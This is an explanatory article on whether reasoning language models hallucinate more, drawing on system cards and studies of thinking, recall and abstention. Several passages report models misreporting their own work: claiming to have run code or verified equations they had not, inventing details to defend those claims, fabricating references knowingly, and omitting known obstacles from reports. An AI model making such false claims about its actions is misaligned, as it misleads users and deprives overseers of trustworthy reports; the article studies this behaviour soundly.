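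OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version and test run. That is a lot for a rate of 4.2%. With 300 test items, the usual margin of error would be about 2.3 points, enough to cover the change, but with 1,000 items it would be only about 1.2. Outsiders cannot tell which applies because the system card does not give the number of items, as two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out to Forlini. The post's scores are also the best at any effort level, so a user on another setting might see more errors.

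Astra is well ahead of Sol in both sets of figures and in the system card. But the 4.2% rate is not comparable with GPT-5.2's 5.8%, because they come from different tests.

Anthropic's recent cards describe changes in both directions. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that hallucination had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. In September, it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often on closed-book questions than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score. Because the net score fell only slightly, a little under half of the additional answers must have been right.

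Some of the false statements in these cards do not come from gaps in knowledge, such as a model's claim that it ran a test or searched the web when it did not. OpenAI lists such cases under alignment or deception instead of hallucination. One of its monitors found that GPT-5.6 Sol had updated a research draft to say that an equation had been "computed and verified", although the model's reasoning contradicted this.

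OpenAI also tests for this directly. In one test, the model gets a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. At maximum effort, Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as Astra. On coding tasks chosen to provoke misleading reports, Sol gave such reports four times as often as Astra. The improvement did not fully carry over to the next release. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

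## Did reasoning models hallucinate more than the models before them?

The idea that reasoning makes models less truthful gained support in April 2025, when OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. On PersonQA, its internal test of facts about people, OpenAI reported hallucination rates of 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% for o1, an earlier reasoning model. In May, The Star's *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, reported that reasoning systems from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek were making more errors. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that hallucinations were "not inherently more prevalent in reasoning models", although the company was working to reduce the higher rates in o3 and o4-mini.

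All three models in OpenAI's comparison write a reasoning trace, so the rise in hallucination rate from 16% to 33% is a difference between two reasoning models and is not evidence that reasoning caused it.

### Did o3 just answer more questions?

OpenAI said o3 hallucinated more because it "tends to make more claims overall", and so makes more accurate claims as well as more false ones. Accuracy did rise, from 47% for o1 to 59% for o3. For o4-mini, which got only 36% right, OpenAI said that smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more.

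These figures allow a rough test of the first explanation if the hallucination rate is the share of all questions answered wrongly. OpenAI did not give the formula in the card, but Kalai and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, use the term this way for SimpleQA. Also, the two PersonQA percentages cannot both be shares of attempted questions, because they would then add up to 100%.

The table applies the same assumption to earlier OpenAI models. Their figures come from OpenAI's system cards for o1 (2024), o3-mini (2025), and GPT-4.5 (2025). The last two columns are derived.

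| Model and date of card | Reasoning model? | Correct | Wrong | Attempted | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, December 2024 | No | 50% | 30% | 80% | 38% |
| o1, December 2024 | Yes | 55% | 20% | 75% | 27% |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | Yes | 22% | 15% | 37% | 41% |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | No | 78% | 19% | 97% | 20% |
| o1, April 2025 | Yes | 47% | 16% | 63% | 25% |
| o3, April 2025 | Yes | 59% | 33% | 92% | 36% |
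| o4-mini, April 2025 | Yes | 36% | 48% | 84% | 57% |

In the April figures, o3 attempted 92 of every hundred questions, 29 more than o1. It got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. At o1's error rate of 25% among attempts, o3 would have got about 23 wrong, 7 more than o1. The extra attempts would therefore explain about 7 of the 17 additional errors, and o3's higher error rate among attempts would explain the other 10.

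Even that higher error rate might reflect a greater willingness to answer, since the questions on which o1 abstained were presumably harder. If o3 did exactly as well as o1 on the 63 questions that o1 attempted, then answered 29 of the remaining 37 and got 12 right and 17 wrong, its totals would be the 59 right and 33 wrong that OpenAI reported. Alternatively, o3 may have wrongly answered some questions that o1 got right. We would need the results for individual questions to know, and the card gives only totals.

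The explanation fails for o4-mini, which got 11 fewer questions right than o1 and 32 more wrong. Limited knowledge explains the missing correct answers but not the extra wrong ones, because a model that knows little can still abstain. o3-mini abstained on about 63% of the questions and had the lowest hallucination rate in the table, despite getting only 22% right.

### Comparisons with models that do not reason

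GPT-4o is a more relevant baseline for the claim in the headlines because it answers without a reasoning trace. o1 had higher accuracy than GPT-4o and a lower hallucination rate. o3 got 9 more questions right than GPT-4o and 3 more wrong, so a slightly smaller share of its answers were wrong.

The most striking figure in the New York Times article, a hallucination rate of 79%, was o4-mini's result on SimpleQA. But a few months earlier, GPT-4o-mini, a small model without reasoning, answered 90% of the same test incorrectly and only 9% correctly, compared with 20% correct for o4-mini.

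GPT-4.5 points the other way. OpenAI released it two months before o3, and it got far more of PersonQA right, with far fewer errors, without a reasoning trace. OpenAI described it as its "largest and most knowledgeable model yet", so its size is a likely reason. A person who compared o3 with GPT-4.5 might conclude that reasoning had done great harm, while a person who compared it with GPT-4o might conclude that reasoning had made little difference. (The GPT-4.5 card lists GPT-4o at 28% correct and 52% wrong. Those are GPT-4o-mini's figures in the other cards, so the column is probably mislabeled.)

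The figures for a single model also changed over time. Between December and April, o1's hallucination rate fell from 20% to 16%, and its accuracy fell by 8 points. OpenAI warns that it takes comparison values from the latest versions of its live models, which may differ from the versions it tested at launch. o3's rate was 17 points higher than o1's April rate, but 13 points higher than o1's December rate. OpenAI also published a PersonQA rate for o4-mini that was 12 points lower than the one it had published four months earlier.

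In April 2025, Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, found the rise from 16% to 33% interesting but doubted that it justified dozens of headlines, because as far as he could tell OpenAI had shared no further details of PersonQA. The version of the card he quoted had no results from any other hallucination test.

OpenAI later added SimpleQA, a benchmark whose questions are public. On it, o1 answered 47% of questions correctly and 44% incorrectly, while o3 answered 49% correctly and 51% incorrectly. The 7-point gap in wrong answers was less than half the gap on PersonQA, and OpenAI called the effect minor. In August, OpenAI reported that o3 answered 46% of SimpleQA questions incorrectly, only 2 points above o1's April result.

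The two tests can also give opposite impressions of the same model. On PersonQA, o3-mini mostly abstained, and its hallucination rate was 15%. On SimpleQA its rate was 80%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5*, and it attempted about 95% of the questions. OpenAI did not explain why the model abstained so much less on SimpleQA, but the prompt instructions may have differed. Willison's caution seems right to the extent that a PersonQA rate alone is weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere.

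The strongest evidence that o3 hallucinated more than GPT-4o came from tests of long answers, whose results OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. When the models wrote biographies of notable people without web browsing, OpenAI found that 24.2% of o3's factual claims were false, compared with 5.6% of GPT-4o's. On two other sets of prompts, about specific objects and broad concepts, o3's rates were 7.9% and 5.9%, and GPT-4o's were both about 1%. Because these are shares of claims, making more claims would not by itself raise the rate, although more detailed answers may include more obscure facts. OpenAI used o3 itself, with web access, to list and check the claims.

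Yet o3 and GPT-4o hallucinated at nearly the same rate on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing available. iThinkDifferent's *ChatGPT-5 shows fewer hallucinations but still makes mistakes* gives 12.7% for o3 and 12.9% for GPT-4o. Whether o3 hallucinated more than its non-reasoning predecessor depended on the task and on whether it could look things up.

### Claims about actions that never happened

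Closed-book tests don't measure how often a model makes false claims about its own actions. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, reported that a pre-release version of o3 often described actions it had not taken, such as running Python code when it had no tool for running code. When users questioned these claims, the model often made up more details to defend them. In one conversation, it claimed to have run the code on its own laptop. Transluce also found that OpenAI's other reasoning models falsely claimed to have run code, and did so more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

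Transluce hypothesized several causes. Training that rewards only correct final answers does not reward a model for admitting that it cannot do a task. A model that had tools during training may continue to describe using them when it no longer has them. Another possible cause is specific to how OpenAI ran its reasoning models. In later turns of a conversation, the models could not access their reasoning traces from earlier turns. If a user asked how o3 had obtained a number, the model had no record of its working and might produce a plausible but false account.

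OpenAI had seen something similar in the o1 family when it used a GPT-4o model to check about 102,000 reasoning traces for deception. The monitor flagged 43 of them, or 0.04%, as what OpenAI calls "intentional hallucinations", meaning the trace contained evidence that the model was aware it was making something up. Most involved requests for references that the model could not look up. In one case, the trace included a reminder not to invent references, but the model then supplied some anyway. OpenAI searched for the first one and could not find it.

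In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI acknowledged that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, including claims to have completed tasks that it had not. When OpenAI tested models with questions about images it had removed, it classified 87% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 9% for its successor, gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI had trained the newer model on impossible tasks of this kind and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do them. The test was designed to provoke deception, so the 87% doesn't measure how often o3 was deceptive in everyday use, but the large drop suggests that training can change the behavior.

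### Reasoning models and their starting models

A better comparison is between a reasoning model and the ordinary language model its developer built it from. In May 2025, Yao and colleagues made twelve such comparisons using open models. They asked each model the SimpleQA questions and 17,944 TriviaQA questions without giving it any documents to consult, and used another reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, to grade the answers.

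They sorted the reasoning models by whether developers had used supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both. The table gives accuracy before and after.

| Starting model → reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| **Both stages** | | |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| GLM-4-9B → GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5% → 4.5% | 48.2% → 50.6% |
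| GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| **Reinforcement learning only** | | |
| MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| **Fine-tuning only** | | |
| Qwen2.5-14B → R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1% → 5.2% | 64.3% → 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
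| Llama-3.1-8B → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | 7.8% → 5.2% | 60.6% → 62.3% |

All four models with both stages gained accuracy on both tests. All eight with only one stage lost accuracy on average across the two tests, though four of them gained on one test. Some of the SimpleQA gains are tiny, such as GLM-4-Z1-32B's 0.6 points, which amount to about 26 questions.

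To explain the losses, Yao and colleagues looked for two behaviors in the wrong answers of one model of each type. In "flaw repetition", the trace keeps returning to the same faulty idea in different words, sometimes until the model runs out of room. Asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* said about living in fear, DeepMath-Zero repeated one line of dialogue over and over and never gave an answer. In "think-answer mismatch", the final answer differs from the one in the trace. Asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, a distilled Qwen model settled on Freddie Keppard in its trace and then answered Fred Hager. (The paper lists Keppard as the right answer, but the band was Jelly Roll Morton's.)

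Flaw repetition appeared in 15% to 18% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers, and mismatches appeared in under 5%. For GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had both stages, the rates were about 6% and 1%. For every model, most wrong answers showed neither behavior. DeepMath-Zero got about 66% of TriviaQA questions wrong, so the two behaviors together affected at most about 12% of all questions. Even if the model would otherwise have answered all of those correctly, the behaviors could not explain its entire 20-point drop in accuracy.

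Yao and colleagues also measured calibration on TriviaQA, using the agreement among ten answers to each question as the model's confidence. The expected calibration error fell from 14.6 to 12.0 percentage points in GLM-4-Z1-32B. It rose from 11.4 to 15.6 in DeepMath-Zero, from 11.0 to 18.3 in Qwen3-14B, and from 11.2 to 12.7 in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The evidence that calibration improved in models with both stages comes only from GLM-4-Z1-32B, which started out worse calibrated than the other three and ended about level with R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

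Yao and colleagues also trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal state whether its answer would be correct. They concluded that models trained in one stage had partly lost this information. But nine of the ten probe accuracies they report are identical to the models' own accuracies on TriviaQA, which looks like a mistake in the table and makes this result harder to trust.

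Yao and colleagues did find some evidence against the popular explanation that further training overwrites facts. Laura Perez-Beltrachini, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, had told the New York Times that models trained in this way start focusing on one task and forgetting others. If so, the models whose weights changed most might be expected to lose the most accuracy, but Yao and colleagues found no such pattern. The weights of GLM-4-Z1-32B changed nearly 300 times as much, on average, as those of DeepMath-Zero, yet it gained accuracy while DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points on TriviaQA. The average change is a crude measure of forgetting, though, since a small change to the wrong weights could still make a model forget facts.

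### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

The paper's title is about hallucination, but its main results measure accuracy, which does not separate false answers from abstentions. Suppose DeepSeek-V3 abstained on 30 of every 100 SimpleQA questions and R1 on only 5. V3 would then have given about 46 false answers and R1 about 67, even though R1 got more right. A reasoning trace that loops without reaching an answer lowers accuracy but gives the user no false information.

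Yao and colleagues began with two findings that seemed to conflict. DeepSeek reported that R1 did better than its predecessor on SimpleQA, while OpenAI reported that o3 hallucinated more than o1. These findings may be compatible, because o3 was also more accurate than o1.

The link between training stages and accuracy is also uncertain. Yao and colleagues did not train any models themselves, and they note that a stricter study would hold the training data and other settings constant. They compared R1 with the finished V3 chat model because the base model from which DeepSeek had built R1 was too expensive to run. Most of the models with both stages were also their developers' main products, while most of those trained by reinforcement learning alone were experimental. DeepSeek later trained R1 further on general material, which may have helped its factual accuracy more than the combination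 of the two stages did. The study does show that reasoning training doesn't always reduce factual accuracy, and it gives developers of small or experimental reasoning models a good reason to test for such losses.

### What happened with later models

The pattern that caused the alarm did not hold for gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI released four months after o3. On the same long-answer tests without browsing, its rate of false claims was 3.7% in biographies, compared with o3's 24.2%, and 1.1% and 1.4% on the other two sets. With browsing, OpenAI found rates of 1% or less for gpt-5-thinking and between 4.5% and 5.7% for o3. On prompts resembling ChatGPT conversations, gpt-5-thinking's rate was 4.5%, compared with 12.7% for o3 and 9.6% for gpt-5-main, the version of GPT-5 that answered without a reasoning trace.

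Progress on short closed-book questions was much slower. gpt-5-thinking got 55% of SimpleQA right and 40% wrong, while o3 got 54% right and 46% wrong in the same card. The large gains came later, as the AA-Omniscience results show. Models still give false answers, and Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (May 2026) reported that efforts to ground answers in documents brought greater accuracy, "but not 100%".

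Comparing successive models can show whether the new one makes more errors on a given test, but it is poor evidence about the effect of reasoning, because developers also change the model's size, its training data and how readily it abstains. Of the twelve pairs in Yao and colleagues' study, only the Qwen3-32B pair avoids this problem, because it compares one model with thinking off and on. Accuracy was 0.9 points higher on SimpleQA and 4 points higher on TriviaQA with thinking on.

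## Does thinking before answering help a model recall facts?

Qwen3-32B does better on SimpleQA and TriviaQA with thinking on, even though most of the questions have no steps to work through. The most likely explanation is that a reasoning trace helps the model recall facts it has stored but can't reliably retrieve, called "lost keys". Most of the evidence comes from work by two overlapping teams at Google and a smaller study from Columbia University, all published in early 2026.

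### Stored facts and retrievable facts

OpenAI and Google do not publish the weights of GPT-5 or Gemini, so Calderon and colleagues had to infer from the models' answers which facts they had stored. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the passage leading up to each fact. One passage describes the Scottish band Love and Money, which three former members of Friends Again formed "along with bassist". A model that continues with "Bobby Paterson" has presumably stored the fact. Chat models don't always continue a text as intended, so in a second version the passage ended with a question. Each model made eight attempts at each version with thinking off. The researchers counted a fact as stored if more than half of the gradable answers to either version were right.

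The standard for knowing a fact was stricter. The model no longer saw the passage, and it had to answer all four questions correctly, where before one of two was enough. Two questions asked for the bassist in different wordings. The other two worked in reverse, asking which band Bobby Paterson had formed with the three musicians. Calderon and colleagues asked all four with thinking on and with thinking off.

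The table shows the results for six of the 13 models, as percentages of all facts. The last column includes a few facts, at most 1% in these models, that a model had apparently not stored but got right with thinking.

| Model | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Stored but not known | Not stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.8 |
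| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0 | 19.2 | 26.9 | 8.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.7 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to retrieve 26% and 34%, respectively. Thinking recovered more than half of these. Across all the models trained to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had stored but could not recall directly, and at most about 20% of those they had not stored. This suggests that thinking does not work mainly by educated guessing, which should have helped more with the facts that were not stored.

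The test makes the problem look larger than it would to a user because it counts a fact as unknown if the model fails any one of four questions. The failure rate for a single question is lower than 26% or 34%. But the test also uses facts from Wikipedia, which is among the texts that developers are most likely to train on. This makes the problem look smaller, since models probably store a lower share of obscure facts such as those in SimpleQA.

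### Rare facts and reversed questions

Thinking helped most with the facts that were hardest to retrieve. Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, taken from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, with popular facts, taken from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. But without thinking, it could retrieve 63.3% of the stored rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the stored popular ones. Thinking added 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones.

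The pattern was similar for reversed questions. Without thinking, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had stored and both reversed questions for 74%. Thinking raised the first figure by 12 points and the second by 19, nearly closing the gap. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the models. A model that can pick "Love and Money" from a list has stored the link between the band and the bassist in some usable form, even if it can't produce the name unprompted.

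With thinking on, the models trained to reason gave right answers more consistently. This is evidence against the explanation that thinking only makes answers more varied, so that a right one occasionally turns up by luck. Calderon and colleagues also told Gemma 3, which has no such training, to think step by step. It then answered more questions correctly at least once, but fewer reliably. Training for reasoning may therefore be what makes a reasoning trace useful for recall, although the model families also differ in other ways.

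*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) provides independent support using a much simpler intervention. The researchers gave the model the first token of the correct answer, which might be "Bobby" for the bassist, and let it continue. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on questions whose answers were longer than one token. A random first token lowered accuracy.

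A hint like "Bobby" can help a model guess a name it never stored, so Sok and colleagues compared correct first tokens with wrong ones of the same type that the model had considered equally likely. The models continued the correct ones more confidently. Reasoning also corrected most of the errors that the hint corrected, at least in some attempts. The method is impractical because it requires knowing the answer, but it suggests that many models go wrong at the first word and then complete the wrong name.

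### Answers that repeated attempts do not find

Thinking might only make a fairly likely answer more likely, or it might bring out answers that the model would otherwise almost never give. One attempt per question cannot separate these possibilities. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues used a measure called pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If each attempt at a question has a probability *p* of being right, then

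pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* at 2%, pass@1 is 2%, pass@10 is 18% and pass@100 is 87%. The score on a test is the average over its questions. Since nobody knows *p* exactly, researchers generate *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones, and work out how often a random selection of *k* would include a correct one. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives the standard estimate:

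1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If 2 of 100 attempts are right, the estimate of pass@10 is 19%.

Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all run with thinking on or off, so the stored facts were the same in both conditions. They generated up to 100 answers to each of 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a set built from templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?". Thinking raised pass@*k* for every model on both tests, and the gap often widened as *k* grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, thinking nearly doubled the score at some values of *k*. If thinking had only made likely answers more likely, the gap should have closed as *k* grew, because enough attempts without thinking would have found the same answers.

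About 90% of the SimpleQA Verified questions need only one fact and no reasoning. Thinking did not help more on the other 10%, though with fewer than 100 such questions a real difference could have gone unnoticed.

But pass@*k* is a generous measure. A model that names 99 wrong bands and Oasis once gets full marks for that question at *k* = 100, while a user who asks once would almost certainly get a false answer. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that as *k* grows, the score comes to measure only whether the model has any chance of success. A high score therefore shows that the model can produce the right answer, but not that it can tell that answer from the wrong ones.

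### What the trace contributes

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the content of a reasoning trace matters by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then having the model answer. Compared with no thinking, accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the gain did not come only from switching the model into its thinking mode. This supports the idea that extra tokens help partly by allowing more computation.

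With its real traces, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9%, on slightly smaller sets of questions. So the meaningless text gave most of the benefit for a user who asks once. At larger values of *k*, the meaningless text never matched real thinking, no matter how long the researchers made it. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit grew until the repeated text reached about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

The rest of the benefit seems to come from related facts. When asked to name the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, the model answered "Jitari Malla." With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. Gekhman and colleagues then removed the statement that revealed the answer from the facts in the trace and gave the model the remaining facts with thinking off. It again named Birendra. When they gave it meaningless text of the same length instead, it named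 the seventh king.

This example is not quite typical, since counting through a list of kings is itself a kind of step-by-step working, so the overall results are better evidence. On both tests, a short list of related facts worked considerably better than meaningless text of the same length and recovered most of what thinking had added to pass@*k*. On EntityQuestions, replacing the trace with a list of facts worked as well as full thinking and used far fewer tokens. The facts still helped when the researchers removed every mention of the correct answer, including harmless ones.

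### False facts in the trace

The model writes these related facts itself, so some of them are false. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check the facts in 100 traces per question. They left out statements that gave the model's final answer, so a wrong answer could not count as a false fact in its own trace. Traces with only true facts led to a correct answer 41.4% of the time on SimpleQA Verified, compared with 26.4% for traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

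These gaps exaggerate the harm, because a hard question is likely to produce both false facts and wrong answers. To control for difficulty, the researchers compared traces for the same question, using only questions with at least 10 traces that contained false facts and 10 that didn't. They plotted each question's success rate with false facts against its success rate without them, and fitted a line. If false facts made no difference, the slope should be about 1. It was 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions.

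That evidence is weaker than it looks. A success rate based on as few as 10 traces is imprecise, and random error in the rates for the clean traces would flatten the line even if false facts did no harm. The average difference within each question would be a more direct measure. Longer traces also have more chances to include a false fact, and they may be longer because the attempt was already going badly. False facts plausibly mislead the model, but the comparison does not isolate their effect.

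Still, reasoning in a trace can apparently cause a model to get facts wrong that it can otherwise recall. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026), researchers turned each false statement from a set of traces into a separate question, and the model answered nearly 70% of these questions correctly. False statements may also do lasting damage if a model trains on them. In one test in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026), 39 questions included the true fact as an option. The model chose it 27 times at first and 15 times after one pass through the training data, while its choices of a falsehood from its own traces rose from 8 to 14.

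Gekhman and colleagues also estimated how much accuracy a system could gain by filtering its reasoning traces. Keeping only traces that stated some facts would raise Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 30.2%, and keeping only those whose facts were all true would raise it to 31.3%. On EntityQuestions, the same filters would raise accuracy from 56.9% to 58.4% and 59.8%, respectively. The calculation leaves out the few questions with no suitable trace. It also relies on a checker with web search, and a system with web search could look up the answer instead. The result is more useful to developers, who could reward true statements in traces during training.

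### Training a model to recall

Melody Ma and John Hewitt, in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, took a more direct approach and trained a model on recall itself. Telling models to think step by step had slightly improved their recall, which suggested that they did not reason their best about facts by default, although GPT-5.2, the strongest of the four models, also improved on mathematics. Turning reasoning off had a much larger effect than adding the instruction, lowering GPT-OSS-20B's score on TriviaQA from 60.1% to 45.2%.

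Ma and Hewitt then trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning on TriviaQA questions. An exact answer earned 1 point, a longer answer containing the right one earned half a point, and anything else earned nothing. The table shows the share of questions for which the model's main answer contained the right one. Natural Questions consists of real Google searches, and HotpotQA questions require combining facts.

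| Test | Before | After fine-tuning on its own correct traces | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 63.8% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 26.0% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% |

The model improved a lot on TriviaQA but much less on tests it had not trained on, and its gain on SimpleQA could be due to chance. What the model learned is also unclear. Its traces on TriviaQA grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and Ma and Hewitt could see no consistent improvement in the reasoning. For example, when asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considered Rabindranath Tagore and settled on "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model's trace simply gave Rudyard Kipling.

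A later revision of *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) argues that the experiment doesn't separate better access to stored facts from exposure to the training questions. In the paper's own experiment, a model trained on rare facts was tested on common facts of other kinds, and it could produce some that it couldn't before training. Exposure to the training questions can't explain that improvement. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) attributes improvements in recall to reinforcement learning even when the model answers without a reasoning trace. So training can improve recall, but perhaps not by improving the model's reasoning.

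### Why better recall may not mean fewer false answers

Overall accuracy can rise even when many answers get worse. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five sizes of Qwen3 the same TriviaQA questions with thinking off and on, and counted how many answers changed. The last column is calculated from the other two.

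| Qwen3 model | Wrong without thinking, right with it | Right without thinking, wrong with it | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 12.32% | 5.38% | +6.94 |
| 4B | 12.15% | 5.83% | +6.32 |
| 8B | 11.74% | 7.50% | +4.24 |
| 14B | 10.45% | 6.75% | +3.70 |
| 32B | 10.22% | 6.27% | +3.95 |

The 32B model gained about 4 points with thinking, which matches what Yao and colleagues found on the same test. In every hundred questions, it corrected roughly 10 wrong answers and lost roughly 6 right ones. The 8B model lost about one in seven of the answers it had got right without thinking. Wang and colleagues read traces that ended in such losses and often found phrases like "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". Some of the changes may be random, since a model can give different answers to the same question in the same mode.

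None of these experiments shows how thinking affects the number of false answers. Wang and colleagues, like Ma and Hewitt, measured only accuracy. Calderon and colleagues excluded abstentions from their grades, so a model that answered a question correctly three times and abstained five times would get the same perfect grade as one that was right all eight times. Calderon and colleagues found few abstentions, but their test provides little evidence about how a model behaves when it can't recall a fact.

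Better recall can't help when a question asks about something that doesn't exist. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up more than 62,000 terms and names. An answer that treated "Battle for Wagner" as a real event, for example, counted as a hallucination. The researchers found that reasoning models often abstained at lower rates than smaller general-purpose models. But the study compared different models, so the cause may be how developers trained them and not the thinking itself.

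## Does switching thinking on, or thinking longer, lower the hallucination rate?

Researchers can isolate the effect of thinking by testing one model with thinking off, then on, then with longer traces. Switching thinking on usually raises accuracy, and in some models it also sharply reduces false answers. Longer traces tend to bring smaller gains. In several models from 2025, longer traces led to many more false answers, mainly because the models abstained less often.

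The most detailed evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who released their study in September 2025 and later extended it to 14 models. They asked the models 800 questions from SimpleQA, 824 from FRAMES and 600 from FACTS Parametric, without access to search. They define the hallucination rate as the share of all questions answered wrongly. They also report accuracy, so readers can work out how often the models abstained.

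### Thinking on or off

Six of the models can answer with little or no reasoning trace. The table shows their SimpleQA results with thinking off and then on. The last two columns are derived.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 55% → 44% | 55% → 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 3% → 37% | 85% → 65% |
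| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 58% → 30% | 70% → 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 40% → 28% | 62% → 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 19% → 67% | 95% → 90% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 47% → 64% | 92% → 91% |

GPT-5 got twice as many questions right, gave fewer false answers and abstained less. GPT-5 mini's false answers fell by 42 points, while its correct answers rose by 7 points and its abstentions by 35. Qwen3-8B had the largest fall in false answers, but only because it abstained far more often, and it got no more questions right.

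By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 gave more false answers with thinking on, because they attempted more questions and about the same share of their answers were wrong. Gemini also gave more correct answers.

The rows are hard to compare because only the prompts for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 left out the instruction to answer only when sure. The traces were also short, averaging about 190 to 620 tokens, so the table shows the effect of only a little thinking.

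On FRAMES, whose questions take several steps to answer, thinking raised the accuracy of all six models. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 14.6% to 64.9%. Its false answers also rose, from 10.4% to 15.4% of questions, but without thinking it had abstained on three quarters of them. False answers fell in four of the other five models and barely changed in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The gain in accuracy also varies on AA-Omniscience, a test by Jackson and colleagues. On its leaderboard in March 2026, DeepSeek V3.2 had an accuracy of 24% without thinking and 33% with it. Gemini 3 Flash went from 46% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 41% to 46%. But Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 22%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell slightly, from 27% to 25%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had gained 10 points on SimpleQA, perhaps because it abstained so often there without thinking.

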